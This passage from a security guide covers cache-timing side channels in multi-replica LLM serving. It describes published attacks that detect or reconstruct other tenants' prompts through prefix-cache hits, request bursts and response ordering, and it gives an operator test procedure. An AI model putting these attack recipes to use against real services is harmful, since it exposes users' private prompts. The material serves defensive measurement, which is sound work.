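Popular instructions usually end up on several replicas. llm-d's router then chooses among them mostly by load, as the earlier four-replica example showed. A router that always takes the longest match, as SGLang's did in a balanced fleet, instead sends the probe to a replica that holds the victim's text. If $k$ replicas hold the instructions and the victim's private field adds only 20 tokens, $\pi$ under llm-d's rule is about $1/k$ unless the replicas are idle. Prompts with a short private field at the end of a long template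 are therefore more exposed behind a longest-match router. Extra copies of the victim's own text don't protect it under either rule, since a probe hits on whichever copy it reaches.

Overload lowers $\pi$ because a saturation override can send the probe to the least busy replica, which may not be the victim's. Sun and Xiao report in *Where the Savings Go* that providers describe keeping entries for about five minutes to 24 hours, so an attacker can wait for a quieter moment. Repeating a misplaced probe is less useful, because the first attempt leaves a copy on another replica, and that copy matches the prompt as well as the victim's does.

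The attack itself can also unbalance the fleet. Sun and Xiao detect a hit by timing short requests that the attacker sends in a burst around the probe. For a 1,024-token text, the burst contains 52 requests. If most of them accumulate on one replica of an evenly loaded fleet, they exceed the difference of 32 requests that SGLang's router tolerated by default in November 2025, and the router would start sending requests elsewhere. The same burst would stay within the limit of 64 from April 2026. These predictions follow from the documented rules. Sun and Xiao did not test them, since their experiment used a router with no documented load limit.

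### Measurements on two and four replicas

The main direct evidence comes from Sun and Xiao, who ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two and four vLLM replicas behind the router of the vLLM production stack. Each replica had its own L40S GPU and cache. For the other tenants' traffic, they replayed the conversation part of a 2023 trace from Azure's language-model service, at a quarter and at half of the rate that saturates a replica.

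In each trial, the victim sent either the text that the attacker would test or an unrelated text of the same length, with equal probability. The attacker then tried to tell which text the victim had sent. Every trial used fresh random text, so text cached in an earlier trial could not produce a hit.

The short requests around a probe reveal a hit only if they run on the same replica as the probe. In the tests with cache-aware routing, the attacker therefore first sent prefixes that nobody else used, and learned from them which requests shared a replica. The attacker then took one reading per replica. A cache-aware router keeps sending a known prefix to the same replica, so the attacker can use a private prefix to reach a particular replica without seeing its address.

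The table gives the one-shot advantage. In the "one probe" rows, the attacker sent a single probe under round robin. In the "one per replica" rows, the attacker sent a copy of the probe to each replica.

| Replicas | Routing | Text length (tokens) | Quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cache-aware | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Cache-aware | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 4 | Cache-aware | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
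| 4 | Cache-aware | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Round robin, one probe | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Round robin, one probe | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Round robin, one per replica | 1,024 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Round robin, one per replica | 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Round robin, one per replica | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 4 | Round robin, one per replica | 4,096 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

On two replicas, round robin cut the advantage for 1,024-token texts almost exactly in half, as $1/N$ predicts. On four, a quarter of the cache-aware results would be 0.18 and 0.15, but the attacker got only 0.02 and 0.11. In those trials the probe reached the victim's replica 13% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from even spreading. Chance may explain part of the difference, and round robin's fixed order may too, because the number of requests the attacker sends before the probe affects where the probe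 lands. An operator with four replicas should therefore plan for a quarter of the single-replica advantage and not rely on getting a result as low as 0.02.

Sending a probe to every replica recovered much of the advantage lost under round robin. With four replicas, it rose to 0.41 and 0.34 for 1,024-token texts, still well below the 0.71 and 0.60 under cache-aware routing.

The results for 4,096-token texts are the best evidence that affinity places probes correctly. Since the advantage cannot exceed $\pi$, advantages of 0.90 and 0.98 on four replicas mean that, apart from sampling error, at least nine in ten of those probes reached the victim's text. The lower figures for 1,024-token texts may be due more to difficulty reading the timing than to misplaced probes. Sun and Xiao count any request that reaches the service during the burst as a possible disturbance, and at the same load per replica,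 four replicas receive twice as many requests as two.

The samples are small, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.60 could easily be noise. The cache-aware tests on four replicas used 42 to 55 trials with the text cached and about as many without it, and the 90% interval for the weakest result extends down to 0.47. For the tests with one probe per replica, the lowest interval extends down to 0.19.

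Sun and Xiao also tested cache-aware routing with two replicas on a different GPU, the RTX PRO 6000. The advantage was 0.90 and 0.75 for 4,096-token texts and 0.93 and 0.78 for 16,384-token texts. For 1,024-token texts, it was only 0.14 to 0.45 with the burst designed for the L40S. That burst works poorly on the RTX PRO 6000, so a low advantage in a test doesn't prove that the router keeps probes away from the victim's replica.

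In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao tested up to eight replicas behind cache-aware routing and measured an advantage of up to 0.98 without protection, using the probe's own response time. That measure compares probes that hit with probes that miss, so it doesn't count how many probes reached the wrong replica, but it shows that a hit can remain just as visible in a larger fleet. Sun and Xiao also note that a hit can change which queue a request joins. The router may send the request to the replica that holds the text if there is a match and to another if there isn't, so response times can differ for reasons other than the saved computation.

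All these results are for replicas with separate caches. If the replicas share one store of cached text, a probe can get a cache hit from any of them, and $\pi$ is close to 1 under every routing rule, including random choice. Sun and Xiao have not measured their attack on such a store.

### Honest users lose the same share of the savings

Routing that ignores content makes a probe less likely to hit, but it does the same to everybody else's requests. Sun and Xiao state this as Proposition 3, on dilution. Suppose an honest user and an attacker each send a request that begins with the victim's text, under the same routing and with the caches in the same state. Let $h$ be the number of tokens that a hit saves and $\pi$ the probability that the request reaches a replica holding the text. The proposition then has two parts:

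- The honest request saves $\pi h$ tokens on average.
- The advantage that Sun and Xiao can guarantee for a single probe is $\pi$ times what they can guarantee on one replica.

The guaranteed advantage on one replica is

$$\Pr(\text{reading conditions hold} \mid \text{cached}) + \Pr(\text{reading conditions hold} \mid \text{not cached}) - 1,$$

where the reading conditions are those under which the attacker's reading is always correct, for example that no other request arrives during the burst.

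A router that ignores content sends the honest request and the probe to the replica holding the victim's text with the same probability $\pi$. The honest request saves $h$ tokens if it gets there and none otherwise, so it saves $\pi h$ on average. If the probe gets there, the attacker has the same advantage as on a single replica. If it lands elsewhere, that replica's cache is the same whether or not the victim sent the text, so the reading adds nothing to the attacker's advantage.

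With uniform routing over four replicas, $\pi$ is 1/4. An honest request for a cached text of 1,024 tokens then saves 256 tokens on average, and a guaranteed advantage of 0.96 falls to 0.24.

The proposition also covers repeated requests. All of $i$ independent requests miss the victim's replica with probability $(1-1/N)^i$, so an honest user and an attacker who each send $i$ requests both reach it at least once with probability $1-(1-1/N)^i$. In practice, repetition helps the honest user more than the attacker, because each miss leaves another copy in the fleet. The extra copy makes the honest user's next request more likely to be fast, but it makes the attacker's next hit harder to interpret. An attacker can avoid this problem only by directing each probe to a different replica.

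### Earlier placement attacks on shared clouds

Cloud security researchers studied a similar problem long before language-model services existed. To spy on a victim through shared hardware, an attacker must first get a program onto the victim's physical machine, but the cloud's scheduler controls where that program runs.

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) tried to place virtual machines on the same physical machines as their targets on Amazon's EC2. They first used brute force, launching 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days and checking whether any shared a physical machine with one of 1,686 public web servers. The virtual machines landed on only 78 physical machines and shared one with 141 of the servers, or 8.4%. Launching more helped little because EC2 kept assigning new virtual machines to the same physical machines.

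They then exploited EC2's tendency to put virtual machines that started at about the same time on the same hosts, even if they belonged to different customers. When the researchers started 20 of their own within about five minutes of a victim's, at least one shared the victim's host in 12 of 30 attempts, or 40%. Waiting up to two days made no noticeable difference. This 40% is the chance of reaching a chosen target, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier percentage, which is the share of a large group of targets reached. But the timed attack took only 20 launches per attempt, compared with 1,785 for the earlier one.

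*A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues) later compared three public clouds with a placement policy designed for security. Attackers co-located with victims ten times as often on the public clouds and spent up to $114 less.

A closer parallel to cache-aware routing is a scheduler that lets customers state where they want their programs to run. In *REPTTACK*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked the type that Kubernetes uses, which filters out unsuitable machines and then scores the rest, much as llm-d's router does with replicas. Their attacker copied the victim's stated requirements and preferences, so the scheduler narrowed the choice to the same machines for both. In a real cluster of 40 machines, a single attack program reached the victim's machine up to 60% of the time, compared with the 2.5% expected if each machine were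 equally likely. Adding more attack programs raised the rate at first, but it leveled off below 100%, possibly because the load on the machines had changed between the victim's placement and the attacker's. A change in load can likewise send a probe to a different replica from the victim's.

*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari et al., 2025) studied serverless clouds, where customers submit functions and the provider decides which machine runs them. One simulated scheduler picks a machine from a hash of the largest software package a function needs, so that the machine can reuse packages it already has. On 1,000 simulated machines, an attacker who requested the victim's packages shared a machine with the victim in almost 100% of experiments, while attacks that ignored the package rule never succeeded. Under random scheduling, an attacker who launched enough functions could still cover much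 of the fleet.

Cloud attackers in these studies needed to know something about the victim besides the secret, such as a launch time, a placement preference or a software package. Behind a cache-aware router, an attacker who has the right text needs no other information to find the victim's replica, because the router uses that text to direct the probe. Cloud attackers can recover more easily from a failed placement by shutting the misplaced program down and starting again, whereas a misplaced probe leaves its copy in the cache until the engine evicts it.

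## Judge how clearly a hit shows on the right replica

A probe that reaches the victim's replica must still find the text in memory, and the attacker must be able to notice the hit. If a misplaced probe and a probe for discarded text both look like ordinary misses, the one-shot advantage is roughly

$$\pi \times s \times a.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of co-location, $s$ is the probability that the engine still holds the text when the probe arrives, and $a$ is the attacker's advantage when it does. With $\pi = 0.95$, $s = 0.7$ and $a = 0.98$, the attacker's overall advantage is 0.65.

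### What can hide a hit

Wrong placement, eviction of the victim's text, other tenants' requests in the queue, and differences between replicas can each hide a hit. Cache affinity largely removes wrong placement. Its effects on the other three are mostly inferred, because no published experiment isolates them.

Affinity protects a text from eviction if tenants use it repeatedly, because engines discard the least recently used entries first. Suppose eight replicas together receive a given text about once a minute, at random times, and each engine drops a text after five minutes without use. Under random routing, each replica receives the text every eight minutes on average, so a probe sent to a random replica finds it cached 46% of the time. If affinity sends every use to one replica, a probe finds the text there 99% of the time.

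A text that the victim sends only once stays cached only until its replica needs the memory, which may happen sooner on a popular replica. SGLang's optional `lfu` and `slru` policies favor prefixes with many hits, so they should evict one-off texts sooner and keep shared instructions longer.

Queueing can hide a hit completely. On an L40S GPU running Llama-3.1-8B, a hit on 1,024 tokens saves about 68 ms, and one extra uncached prompt of that length ahead of the probe cancels the saving. Affinity can worsen queueing by concentrating traffic on the replicas that hold popular prefixes, which is one reason Mitra and colleagues changed llm-d's default rule. But affinity also produces more hits, which shorten the queues, so the net effect depends on the traffic.

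Replicas can also differ in hardware, settings and current load, so a hit on a slow one may take as long as a miss on a fast one. Affinity probably helps the attacker here, because a private prefix lets them take their measurements on one replica.

### The saving reaches every request behind the hit

Timing the probe itself often fails to reveal a hit on a busy replica. Sun and Xiao found a clearer signal in the requests that wait behind the probe.

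An engine processes a limited number of tokens in each step. In vLLM, a step first advances the answers already in progress, then uses the rest of the limit for waiting prompts, in order of arrival. The engine starts the next step immediately if any work remains. When a hit removes work from this sequence, the engine reaches every request behind it sooner.

The invented timeline below shows four requests in one queue. The probe needs 100 ms of work on a miss and 30 ms on a hit. For simplicity, the engine handles the requests one at a time.

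| Request, in queue order | Finishes if the probe misses | Finishes if the probe hits | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant's request | 50 ms | 50 ms | 0 ms |
| Probe | 150 ms | 80 ms | 70 ms |
| Short request A | 170 ms | 100 ms | 70 ms |
| Short request B | 190 ms | 120 ms | 70 ms |

Requests A and B do not contain the victim's text, yet each finishes the full 70 ms earlier. Sun and Xiao measured the same effect on an idle vLLM engine, where a 1,024-token hit made each of 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier. SGLang showed the effect too, with gains of 9 to 389 ms for hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens. Answers already in progress also speed up because they share steps with the probe.

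The step limit can magnify a very small saving. If a prompt is slightly too long to fit into one step, its last tokens wait for the next, and removing a little work ahead of it lets it finish a whole step earlier. Sun and Xiao arranged requests so that this happened after a hit on a single 16-token block. Seven of the eight requests behind the probe finished 156 to 162 ms earlier, and the last finished about 30 ms earlier. The probe's own delay gave an advantage of only 0.07, while the delays of the requests behind it gave 0.987. This requires an idle engine, and the attacker cannot detect a hit on a single block this way under load.

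Queueing noise matters much less to an attacker who compares their own short requests from just before and just after the probe. A backlog that already exists delays both groups. What can spoil the comparison is another request that arrives while the attacker's burst is entering the queue. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per second and the burst takes $w$ seconds, the chance that none arrives in that time is

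$$e^{-\lambda w}.$$

At 2.27 requests per second and a 0.1-second window, the chance is 80%. Sun and Xiao checked this formula in 61 settings, and the measured share was within 0.1 of the prediction in 58 of them.

An intruding request does not always cause an error, either, because it has to add an amount of work that the attacker could mistake for the missing saving. For 1,024-token texts, 24 of 44 intruding requests in the harmful range of lengths led to a wrong answer, compared with 3 of 180 outside it. The formula therefore understates how often the attack works on a busy service.

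Gu and colleagues suggested delaying hits until they look like misses. This hides the probe's own speedup, but the requests behind it are still as fast as before. Both signals have the same cause, since any speedup a tenant can observe also carries information.

### One replica under ordinary load

To test the attack with other tenants present, Sun and Xiao replayed the Azure conversation trace on one vLLM replica with an L40S GPU. At half capacity, the replica received 2.27 to 2.93 requests per second from other tenants and typically had 39 to 53 requests running. The attacker sent one probe per text, surrounded by short requests.

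From no load up to half of capacity, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. For 1,024-token texts at a quarter and half of capacity, the probe's own delay gave between −0.03 and 0.19. (A negative value means that the attacker did slightly worse than guessing, which small samples can produce.)

In one of the runs, a hit on 1,024 tokens changed the probe's median delay by only 1 to 16 ms, while the standard deviation of delays was 43 to 91 ms. For 4,096-token texts, the probe's own delay still gave 0.79 to 0.97. An operator who times only the probe could therefore find that long documents are exposed and wrongly conclude that shorter prompts are safe.

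The advantages of 0.98 and above come from the second and third of three runs. In the first, a flaw in the attacker's burst reduced the advantage for 256-token texts to 0.50 without load, 0.87 at a quarter of capacity and 0.94 at half. Sun and Xiao corrected the design before the second run and used exactly the same settings for the third, so it is unlikely that they tuned the attack to one set of data. Each result rests on 37 to 66 trials with the text cached and a similar number without it, and the lowest bound of any 90% interval is 0.941.

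Up to half of capacity, the attacker wrongly answered "cached" in only 1 of 782 trials in which the victim had sent a different text. Using the upper limit on that error rate, Sun and Xiao calculate that a "cached" answer is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is cached, and at least 14% of the time if one in 1,000 is.

They also tried it on an application that answers questions from 429 passages from Wikipedia articles. The application puts the passages it retrieves into the prompt, so a cached passage hints at what the victim asked. Given four candidates, the attacker identified the passage retrieved first in 97% of cases on an idle replica, 95% at a quarter of capacity and 85% at half. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In this test, the attacker knew when the victim asked, which an outsider usually wouldn't.

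The result also held on another trace and another type of model. With traffic from BurstGPT, a trace of mostly short API calls, the advantage was again 0.98 or higher. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its network for each token), the advantage was 0.948 to 1.000 up to half of capacity.

### Where the reading fails

At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. Eviction caused much of the loss. When the cache was 51% to 57% full, the engine had discarded the victim's text before the probe in 2% to 11% of the trials in which the victim had sent it. At 94% full, it had done so in 26% to 32% of them. Eviction at that rate limits the advantage to 0.68 to 0.74, even if the attacker reads every surviving hit correctly.

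The attack itself caused some of that memory pressure by sending about 12,000 tokens before the probe. With a 70-billion-parameter model at half capacity, the attacker's requests overloaded the engine, and the victim's text was gone from the cache in 37% to 54% of trials. The advantage fell from at least 0.98 at a quarter of capacity to 0.44 for 4,096-token texts and 0.46 for 16,384-token texts at half capacity.

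Memory also limited the attack on other systems. On a single H100, the attack's advantage was at least 0.98 when the replica was idle or at a quarter of capacity. It fell to 0.85 and 0.66 at half capacity, where the replica was close to its memory limit. On SGLang, the advantage was 0.96 to 1.00 at the two lower loads for texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. At the request rate that brought vLLM to half capacity, SGLang's memory was nearly full, and the probe found the victim's text in only 3% to 17% of trials.

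High load is still a poor defense, because the attacker can wait for it to drop. In an analysis done after the experiment, Sun and Xiao estimated that an attacker who probed only after an earlier request had finished quickly would have reached 0.98 to 1.00 even at three quarters of capacity. An operator who guarantees retention, or adds memory so that prompts stay cached longer, also prevents the evictions that protected those victims.

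The larger the engine's step, the longer a text must be for an attacker to read it under load, because a given saving from a cache hit shifts the boundaries between steps less. vLLM's default limit on step size ranges from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, depending on the GPU's memory. The L40S uses 2,048, and the burst designs that Sun and Xiao used there could in theory read hits from about 144 tokens. The RTX PRO 6000 uses 8,192, which explains the weak results for 1,024-token texts on that GPU. Long documents remain readable even with larger steps.

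The network between client and replica adds little noise. For clients on another machine, responses from the same step arrived within 0.7 ms of one another 99% of the time, while the reading tolerates errors up to about 38 ms on an L40S. Behind an encrypting proxy, the advantage fell to between 0.882 and 0.975, and false alarms rose from 0.13% to between 2.5% and 2.9%. Sun and Xiao did not isolate the cause or measure how often requests change order over long internet routes, which could matter more than delay. When two server processes accepted requests for one engine, the attacker's own requests arrived out of order and the advantage for 1,024-token texts dropped to 0.38. Sending the burst more slowly restored it to 0.93.

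Operators could add random delays to obscure hits, and Addagada proposed delays with a standard deviation of 20 ms. When Sun and Xiao added such delays to their recorded responses, an attacker who accounted for the regular timing of the engine's steps kept an advantage of at least 0.987 at loads up to half of capacity. On an idle engine, reducing the advantage to 0.1 required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds on every response, depending on the size of the shift. Few services could accept delays that long to keep a cache meant to save fractions of a second.

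### When the engine serves the longest match first

After the router chooses a replica, the engine's scheduler decides which waiting request to run next. Under the longest-prefix-match policy, it picks the request with the most cached tokens at its beginning. This raises the number of hits because the engine uses cached text before having to evict it. It also makes the order of responses depend on what other tenants have sent.

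Suppose a victim's cached prompt begins "Book a table for nine". An attacker who knows the first four words sends three requests, guessing "two", "six" and "nine" for the fifth. If each word is one token, the "nine" request matches five cached tokens and the others match four. When all three are waiting in the queue, the engine serves the "nine" request first.

With only three requests, the right guess might also come back first by chance. Wu and colleagues solved this in PromptPeek, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, by placing the guesses among filler requests. A correct guess returns among the fillers, while the wrong ones return after all of them. The attacker then looks for a gap of many requests and doesn't have to detect the work saved on a single token.

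A slow connection barely affects this signal, because a constant delay moves every response back by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Network delay would hide the correct guess only if it held back one response for as long as the engine takes to process a whole group of requests. This conclusion is inferred from the design, since Wu and colleagues ran their experiments locally and did not test long-distance connections.

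The attack targeted SGLang running Llama2-13B on one A100, with at most 16 requests running at once. The attacker used a second language model to propose likely next tokens. The headline success rates, which include partial recoveries, are 95% when the attacker knows nothing about the prompt, 98% when recovering a template from a known input, and 99% when recovering the input to a known template. The table gives complete recoveries and the average number of guesses per token.

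| Prompts tested | Recovered in full, nothing known | Guesses per token | Input recovered in full, template known | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 fill-in templates from a prompt marketplace | 31% | 212 | 94% | 132 |
| 153 role-playing prompts | 78% | 126 | 99% | 68 |
| 1,000 instructions | 90% | 172 | 99.7% | 50 |

The number of guesses per token varied widely around the averages. More than 90% of the tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few took thousands. In one question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. The counts exclude filler requests, so the real traffic was higher.

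These tests had only one user sending prompts, far fewer than a busy service would have. In a separate experiment with more users, the average length of the recovered text stayed steady up to about 200 users, or 0.8 requests per second, then fell sharply as new requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory.

### Better guesses reduce the number of requests

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OptiLeak*, kept the order signal and improved the guessing. They assumed that the attacker knows the victim's field, such as medicine or finance, and can train a model on public questions from it. After ordinary training on those questions, they picked out the tokens that the model still ranked low among its guesses. In their example, "skin" ranked 478th after "Patient presents". A second round of training taught the model to prefer such tokens to its confident wrong guesses.

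The table compares the untrained and trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest guessing model tested. The success rates are for attacks limited to 1,000 requests.

| Questions attacked | Requests per token, untrained | Requests per token, trained | Success rate, untrained | Success rate, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 42.0 | 21.6 | 37% | 55% |
| FinanceBench (company finances) | 240.8 | 19.3 | 2% | 90% |
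| PubMedQA (medical research) | 628.5 | 208.7 | 3% | 31% |

Nearly all of the paper's headline 12.48-fold improvement on FinanceBench came from the ordinary first round of training, which alone reduced the number of requests per token to 20.8. Wang and colleagues attribute the large gain to the more uniform wording of the finance questions, of which the test used only 50. On the two medical sets, training cut the number of requests by a factor of two to three, which is probably a better guide for services with varied prompts.

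Training on the right field matters more than model size. After training, the 7B and 14B versions needed more requests than the 3B version. On medical questions, a model trained on finance needed more requests per token than an untrained one, 24% more on MedQA and 54% more on PubMedQA. Training on the other medical set reduced requests by 28% and 23%, respectively. An attacker can therefore prepare more easily for a service built for one profession than for a general chatbot.

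Both attacks assume that the victim's and attacker's requests use the same cache. Wu and colleagues name this co-location as the main open question for public clouds. A cache-aware router would help the attacker achieve it, because every guess repeats the text recovered so far. But the attacker must send many requests at once, and each batch in OptiLeak contained 60. On an evenly loaded fleet, a batch of that size would exceed the load difference that SGLang's router allowed in November 2025 and just fit within the limit of April 2026. If the router splits a batch, the order of responses from different replicas no longer shows which guess was right. Neither paper tested its attack behind a router.

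### The order your engine uses

Longest prefix match was SGLang's default scheduling policy when PromptPeek appeared, but it no longer is. *LLM Query Scheduling with Prefix Reuse* (2025) and a July 2025 version of SGLang's *Hyperparameter Tuning* both list it as the default, and *Hyperparameter Tuning* also notes that sorting a long queue this way takes extra time. By July 2026, SGLang documented first come, first served as the default, and Sun and Xiao found that order in version 0.5.16. Older installations may still use longest prefix match, as may newer ones whose operators set `--schedule-policy lpm`. SGLang still matches single tokens by default (`--page-size` is 1).

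vLLM serves requests in order of arrival by default, and its documented alternative sorts them by assigned priority, not by cached length. Wang and colleagues argue that their method would still work on such engines if the attacker timed each guess, but they did not test this. They also describe vLLM as matching token by token, but it reuses only full blocks, so the request counts from SGLang don't carry over.

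Operators who need longest prefix match could weaken the signal by moving a request forward only if it matches several more tokens than the others, which would force the attacker to guess all of those tokens together. Wu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Serving requests in order of arrival removes the order signal, but cache hits still save time, and the tests that gave attacker advantages of 0.98 served requests in that order.

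The router can also reintroduce cache-dependent ordering. NVIDIA's *Deficit Round Robin Queue Scheduling* describes an optional queue in Dynamo that sorts requests into classes before they reach a replica. Its sample configuration puts requests with fewer than 3,072 uncached tokens into one class and the rest into another, each with its own queueing rule. A 4,000-token probe would change class if 2,000 of its tokens were cached, so its place in the queue could reveal the hit. A probe shorter than 3,072 tokens would stay in the same class whether or not any of it was cached. Nobody has published a test of this, but an operator who enables such classes should treat the router's queue as another place where a hit can show.

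## Test a deployment under each routing policy

Published results come from particular GPUs, models and loads, so operators who want to know how much their own service leaks have to measure it. They can run Sun and Xiao's two-world test, in which the attacker tries to tell whether the victim sent the probed text or a different text. Test account A plays the victim and test account B plays the attacker, first under cache-aware routing and then under round robin.

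### One trial

1. Generate a random text T that nobody has sent before, and an unrelated random text U with the same number of tokens.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, A sends T (a hit trial). On tails, A sends U (a miss trial).
3. Wait for a set time.
4. B sends T once, with the output limited to one token.
5. Apply a rule, fixed in advance, that turns B's measurements into "cached" or "not cached".
6. Never use either text again.

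In miss trials, A sends U instead of nothing so that both kinds of trial put the same load on the service and use the same amount of cache memory. The texts need exact token counts because a short text that misses can return sooner than a long one that hits. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), an audit of the relay OpenRouter, used test prompts made of single letters separated by spaces, since most tokenizers turn each letter into one token.

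If customers can reach the model only through an application, the operator should put T where their private text would go, with the application's own instructions around it. Routers that require a match on some share of the prompt may treat that request differently from T alone. If customers can also call the API directly, the operator should test both kinds of request.

Other tenants' traffic should run throughout the test. The best source is the operator's own request log, provided the replay preserves which prompts share a beginning, because a cache-aware router uses those shared beginnings to distribute load. Replacing every occurrence of a given token block with the same random block preserves the shared beginnings and keeps customers' text out of the test. Public traces such as Azure's contain only times and lengths, so they don't show which prompts share a beginning.

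Both policies need the same replayed load. Alternating them in blocks of perhaps 20 trials helps keep a gradual change in the system from affecting only one policy. After each switch, the replay should run until the caches are about as full as usual before trials resume.

### The rule that decides "cached"

The simplest rule is a threshold on B's time to first token. The operator should choose the threshold on separate trials, because tuning it on the scored trials overstates how well the attacker does. Sun and Xiao fitted their threshold on half of the trials and scored it on the rest. They counted undecided readings as random guesses.

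A threshold on the probe's own delay works for long texts but can miss shorter ones on a busy replica, where a burst of requests around the probe is more sensitive. On an idle replica, four requests are enough. Sun and Xiao sent them 3 ms apart to an L40S GPU, whose engine processes up to 2,048 tokens per step:

- 4,096 fresh tokens, which fill two steps.
- The probe, which consists of the candidate text and $u$ fresh tokens.
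- A request of $2{,}048 - u$ fresh tokens.
- A request of 2,048 fresh tokens.

If the candidate is cached, the second and third requests together fill exactly one step. If it isn't, the end of the third request runs in the next step, and the fourth request fills the rest of that step. The third request's answer arrived about 153 ms after the first's on a hit and 304 to 309 ms after it on a miss. A threshold halfway between these times can distinguish hits from misses.

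Under load, the bursts contained 20 requests for a 4,096-token text, 52 for 1,024 tokens and 176 for 256 tokens. If the service enforces its per-minute limits second by second, B needs a limit of roughly 3,000 requests per minute to send about 50 in one burst. If B's limit is lower, B has to spread the burst over several accounts, as an attacker would. The requests also have to run on the same replica as the probe, which the operator can check in the logs.

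### What to record

For each trial, the operator should log which replica served A, which served B, and how many of B's tokens came from the cache. B's rule may use this information only if customers can see it too.

In systems that follow the Gateway API Inference Extension, a Kubernetes standard for routing to model servers, the router passes its choice of replica to the proxy in `x-gateway-destination-endpoint`. According to the standard's *Implementer's Guide*, the router can also name a fallback replica. The log should therefore record the replica that answered, which may not be the router's first choice.

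The hit trials then give the co-location rate, the share of co-located probes that found the text still in memory, and how often B noticed the hit. Recording these separately shows whether a low advantage comes from the router, from eviction or from B failing to notice hits.

### A worked example

In this invented example, four replicas serve the replayed load, and the coin flips happen to produce 60 hit trials and 60 miss trials under each policy. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

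| | Cache-aware routing | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| "Cached" in hit trials | 51 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| "Cached" in miss trials | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| One-shot advantage | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.88) | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.31) |
| Co-located hit trials | 57 of 60, or 95% (86% to 98%) | 15 of 60, or 25% (16% to 37%) |
| "Cached" in co-located hit trials | 51 of 57 | 12 of 15 |
| Advantage given co-location | 0.84 (0.71 to 0.91) | 0.75 (0.48 to 0.88) |

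The advantage given co-location is the rate of "cached" answers in co-located hit trials minus the rate in all miss trials. For round robin, that is 12/15 − 3/60 = 0.75. Multiplying by the co-location rate of 25% gives 0.19, close to the measured 0.18.

The intervals for the advantage come from Newcombe's method, which first finds a Wilson interval for each proportion. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of "cached" answers in hit and miss trials, with intervals from $l_1$ to $u_1$ and from $l_2$ to $u_2$, the limits are

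$$p_1 - p_2 - \sqrt{(p_1-l_1)^2 + (u_2-p_2)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad p_1 - p_2 + \sqrt{(u_1-p_1)^2 + (p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

For cache-aware routing, the Wilson intervals for the two proportions are 0.739 to 0.919 and 0.017 to 0.137. The lower limit for their difference is therefore $0.80 - \sqrt{0.111^2 + 0.087^2} = 0.66$.

The two policies clearly differ in overall advantage, but the data don't show a difference once the probe reaches the right replica. Round robin protects the victim here almost entirely by sending the probe to the wrong replica, so 0.18 isn't an upper limit for an attacker who can probe every replica.

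Sixty trials of each kind are enough to separate these policies but not to measure a small advantage precisely. Narrowing the round-robin interval to about ±0.05 would take roughly 350 of each. Estimates conditional on co-location need even more, because only a quarter of the hit trials count towards them. Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes a large sample. If B makes no false alarms in 60 miss trials, the true rate could still be about 5%, which would produce many false alarms for an attacker who tests thousands of candidates.

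Tests with a handful of trials can show that sharing exists but give only a rough estimate of how often it occurs. Sun and colleagues found cache hits in all three trials where two customers' requests used the same provider key, and in none of the three where the keys differed. The 95% intervals for the hit rate are 29% to 100% with the same key and 0% to 71% with different keys.

### How the test goes wrong

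If the operator reuses a text, B's probe can hit a copy left by an earlier trial. Miss trials then show cached tokens, and false alarms become more common as the test goes on.

A more misleading error is a baseline of "uncached" requests that hit the cache. Both groups are then equally fast, so the deployment seems safe. Addagada accepted a run only if the server's `prefix_cache_hits_total` counter showed a hit rate below 5% for the uncached requests and two independent blocks of measurements agreed (they differed by 1.14%). When other tenants are sending traffic, the server-wide counter also includes their hits, so the operator needs the cached-token count of each probe. Hits on an application's standard instructions are expected and aren't errors.

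Addagada also checked that the uncached times were physically possible. Processing a prompt token takes about two operations per model parameter. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, processing 2,119 tokens in 149.6 ms requires 216 trillion operations per second, or 69% of the A100's peak. An "uncached" request that finished in the 32.8 ms measured for hits would have needed more than 300% of the peak, which would mean that the engine had reused cached work.

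If the cache evicts T before the probe, a co-located hit trial will show no cached tokens from T. The operator should include these trials in the overall advantage, since real attackers face eviction too, and report how many there were. Repeating the test with a shorter wait between A and B shows whether a faster attacker would have detected the text.

Testing only on an idle service can make round robin appear to keep tenants on separate replicas. If the two test accounts send the only traffic, A's request goes to one replica and B's to the next, so the co-location rate is zero. With other traffic, the rate should be near 25% on four replicas. An idle test also never triggers a saturation override and rarely causes eviction. The idle test is still worth running for cache-aware routing, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period. A complete test covers the quietest hours, ordinary load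 and the daily peak.

A poor rule produces a low advantage given co-location even though the logs show that the engine reused T. Sun and Xiao designed a burst for 1,024-token texts on the L40S, but it revealed no step boundaries on an H100. Cache hits can even be slower than misses. When Fahey tested the provider Groq directly with one account, requests after the cache was filled took 766 ms on average, compared with 460 ms for misses, although the usage field confirmed that caching worked. A rule that classifies faster requests as hits would do worse than guessing there. To catch such problems, the operator can first run some trials with both accounts pinned to one replica.

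### Testing a provider from outside

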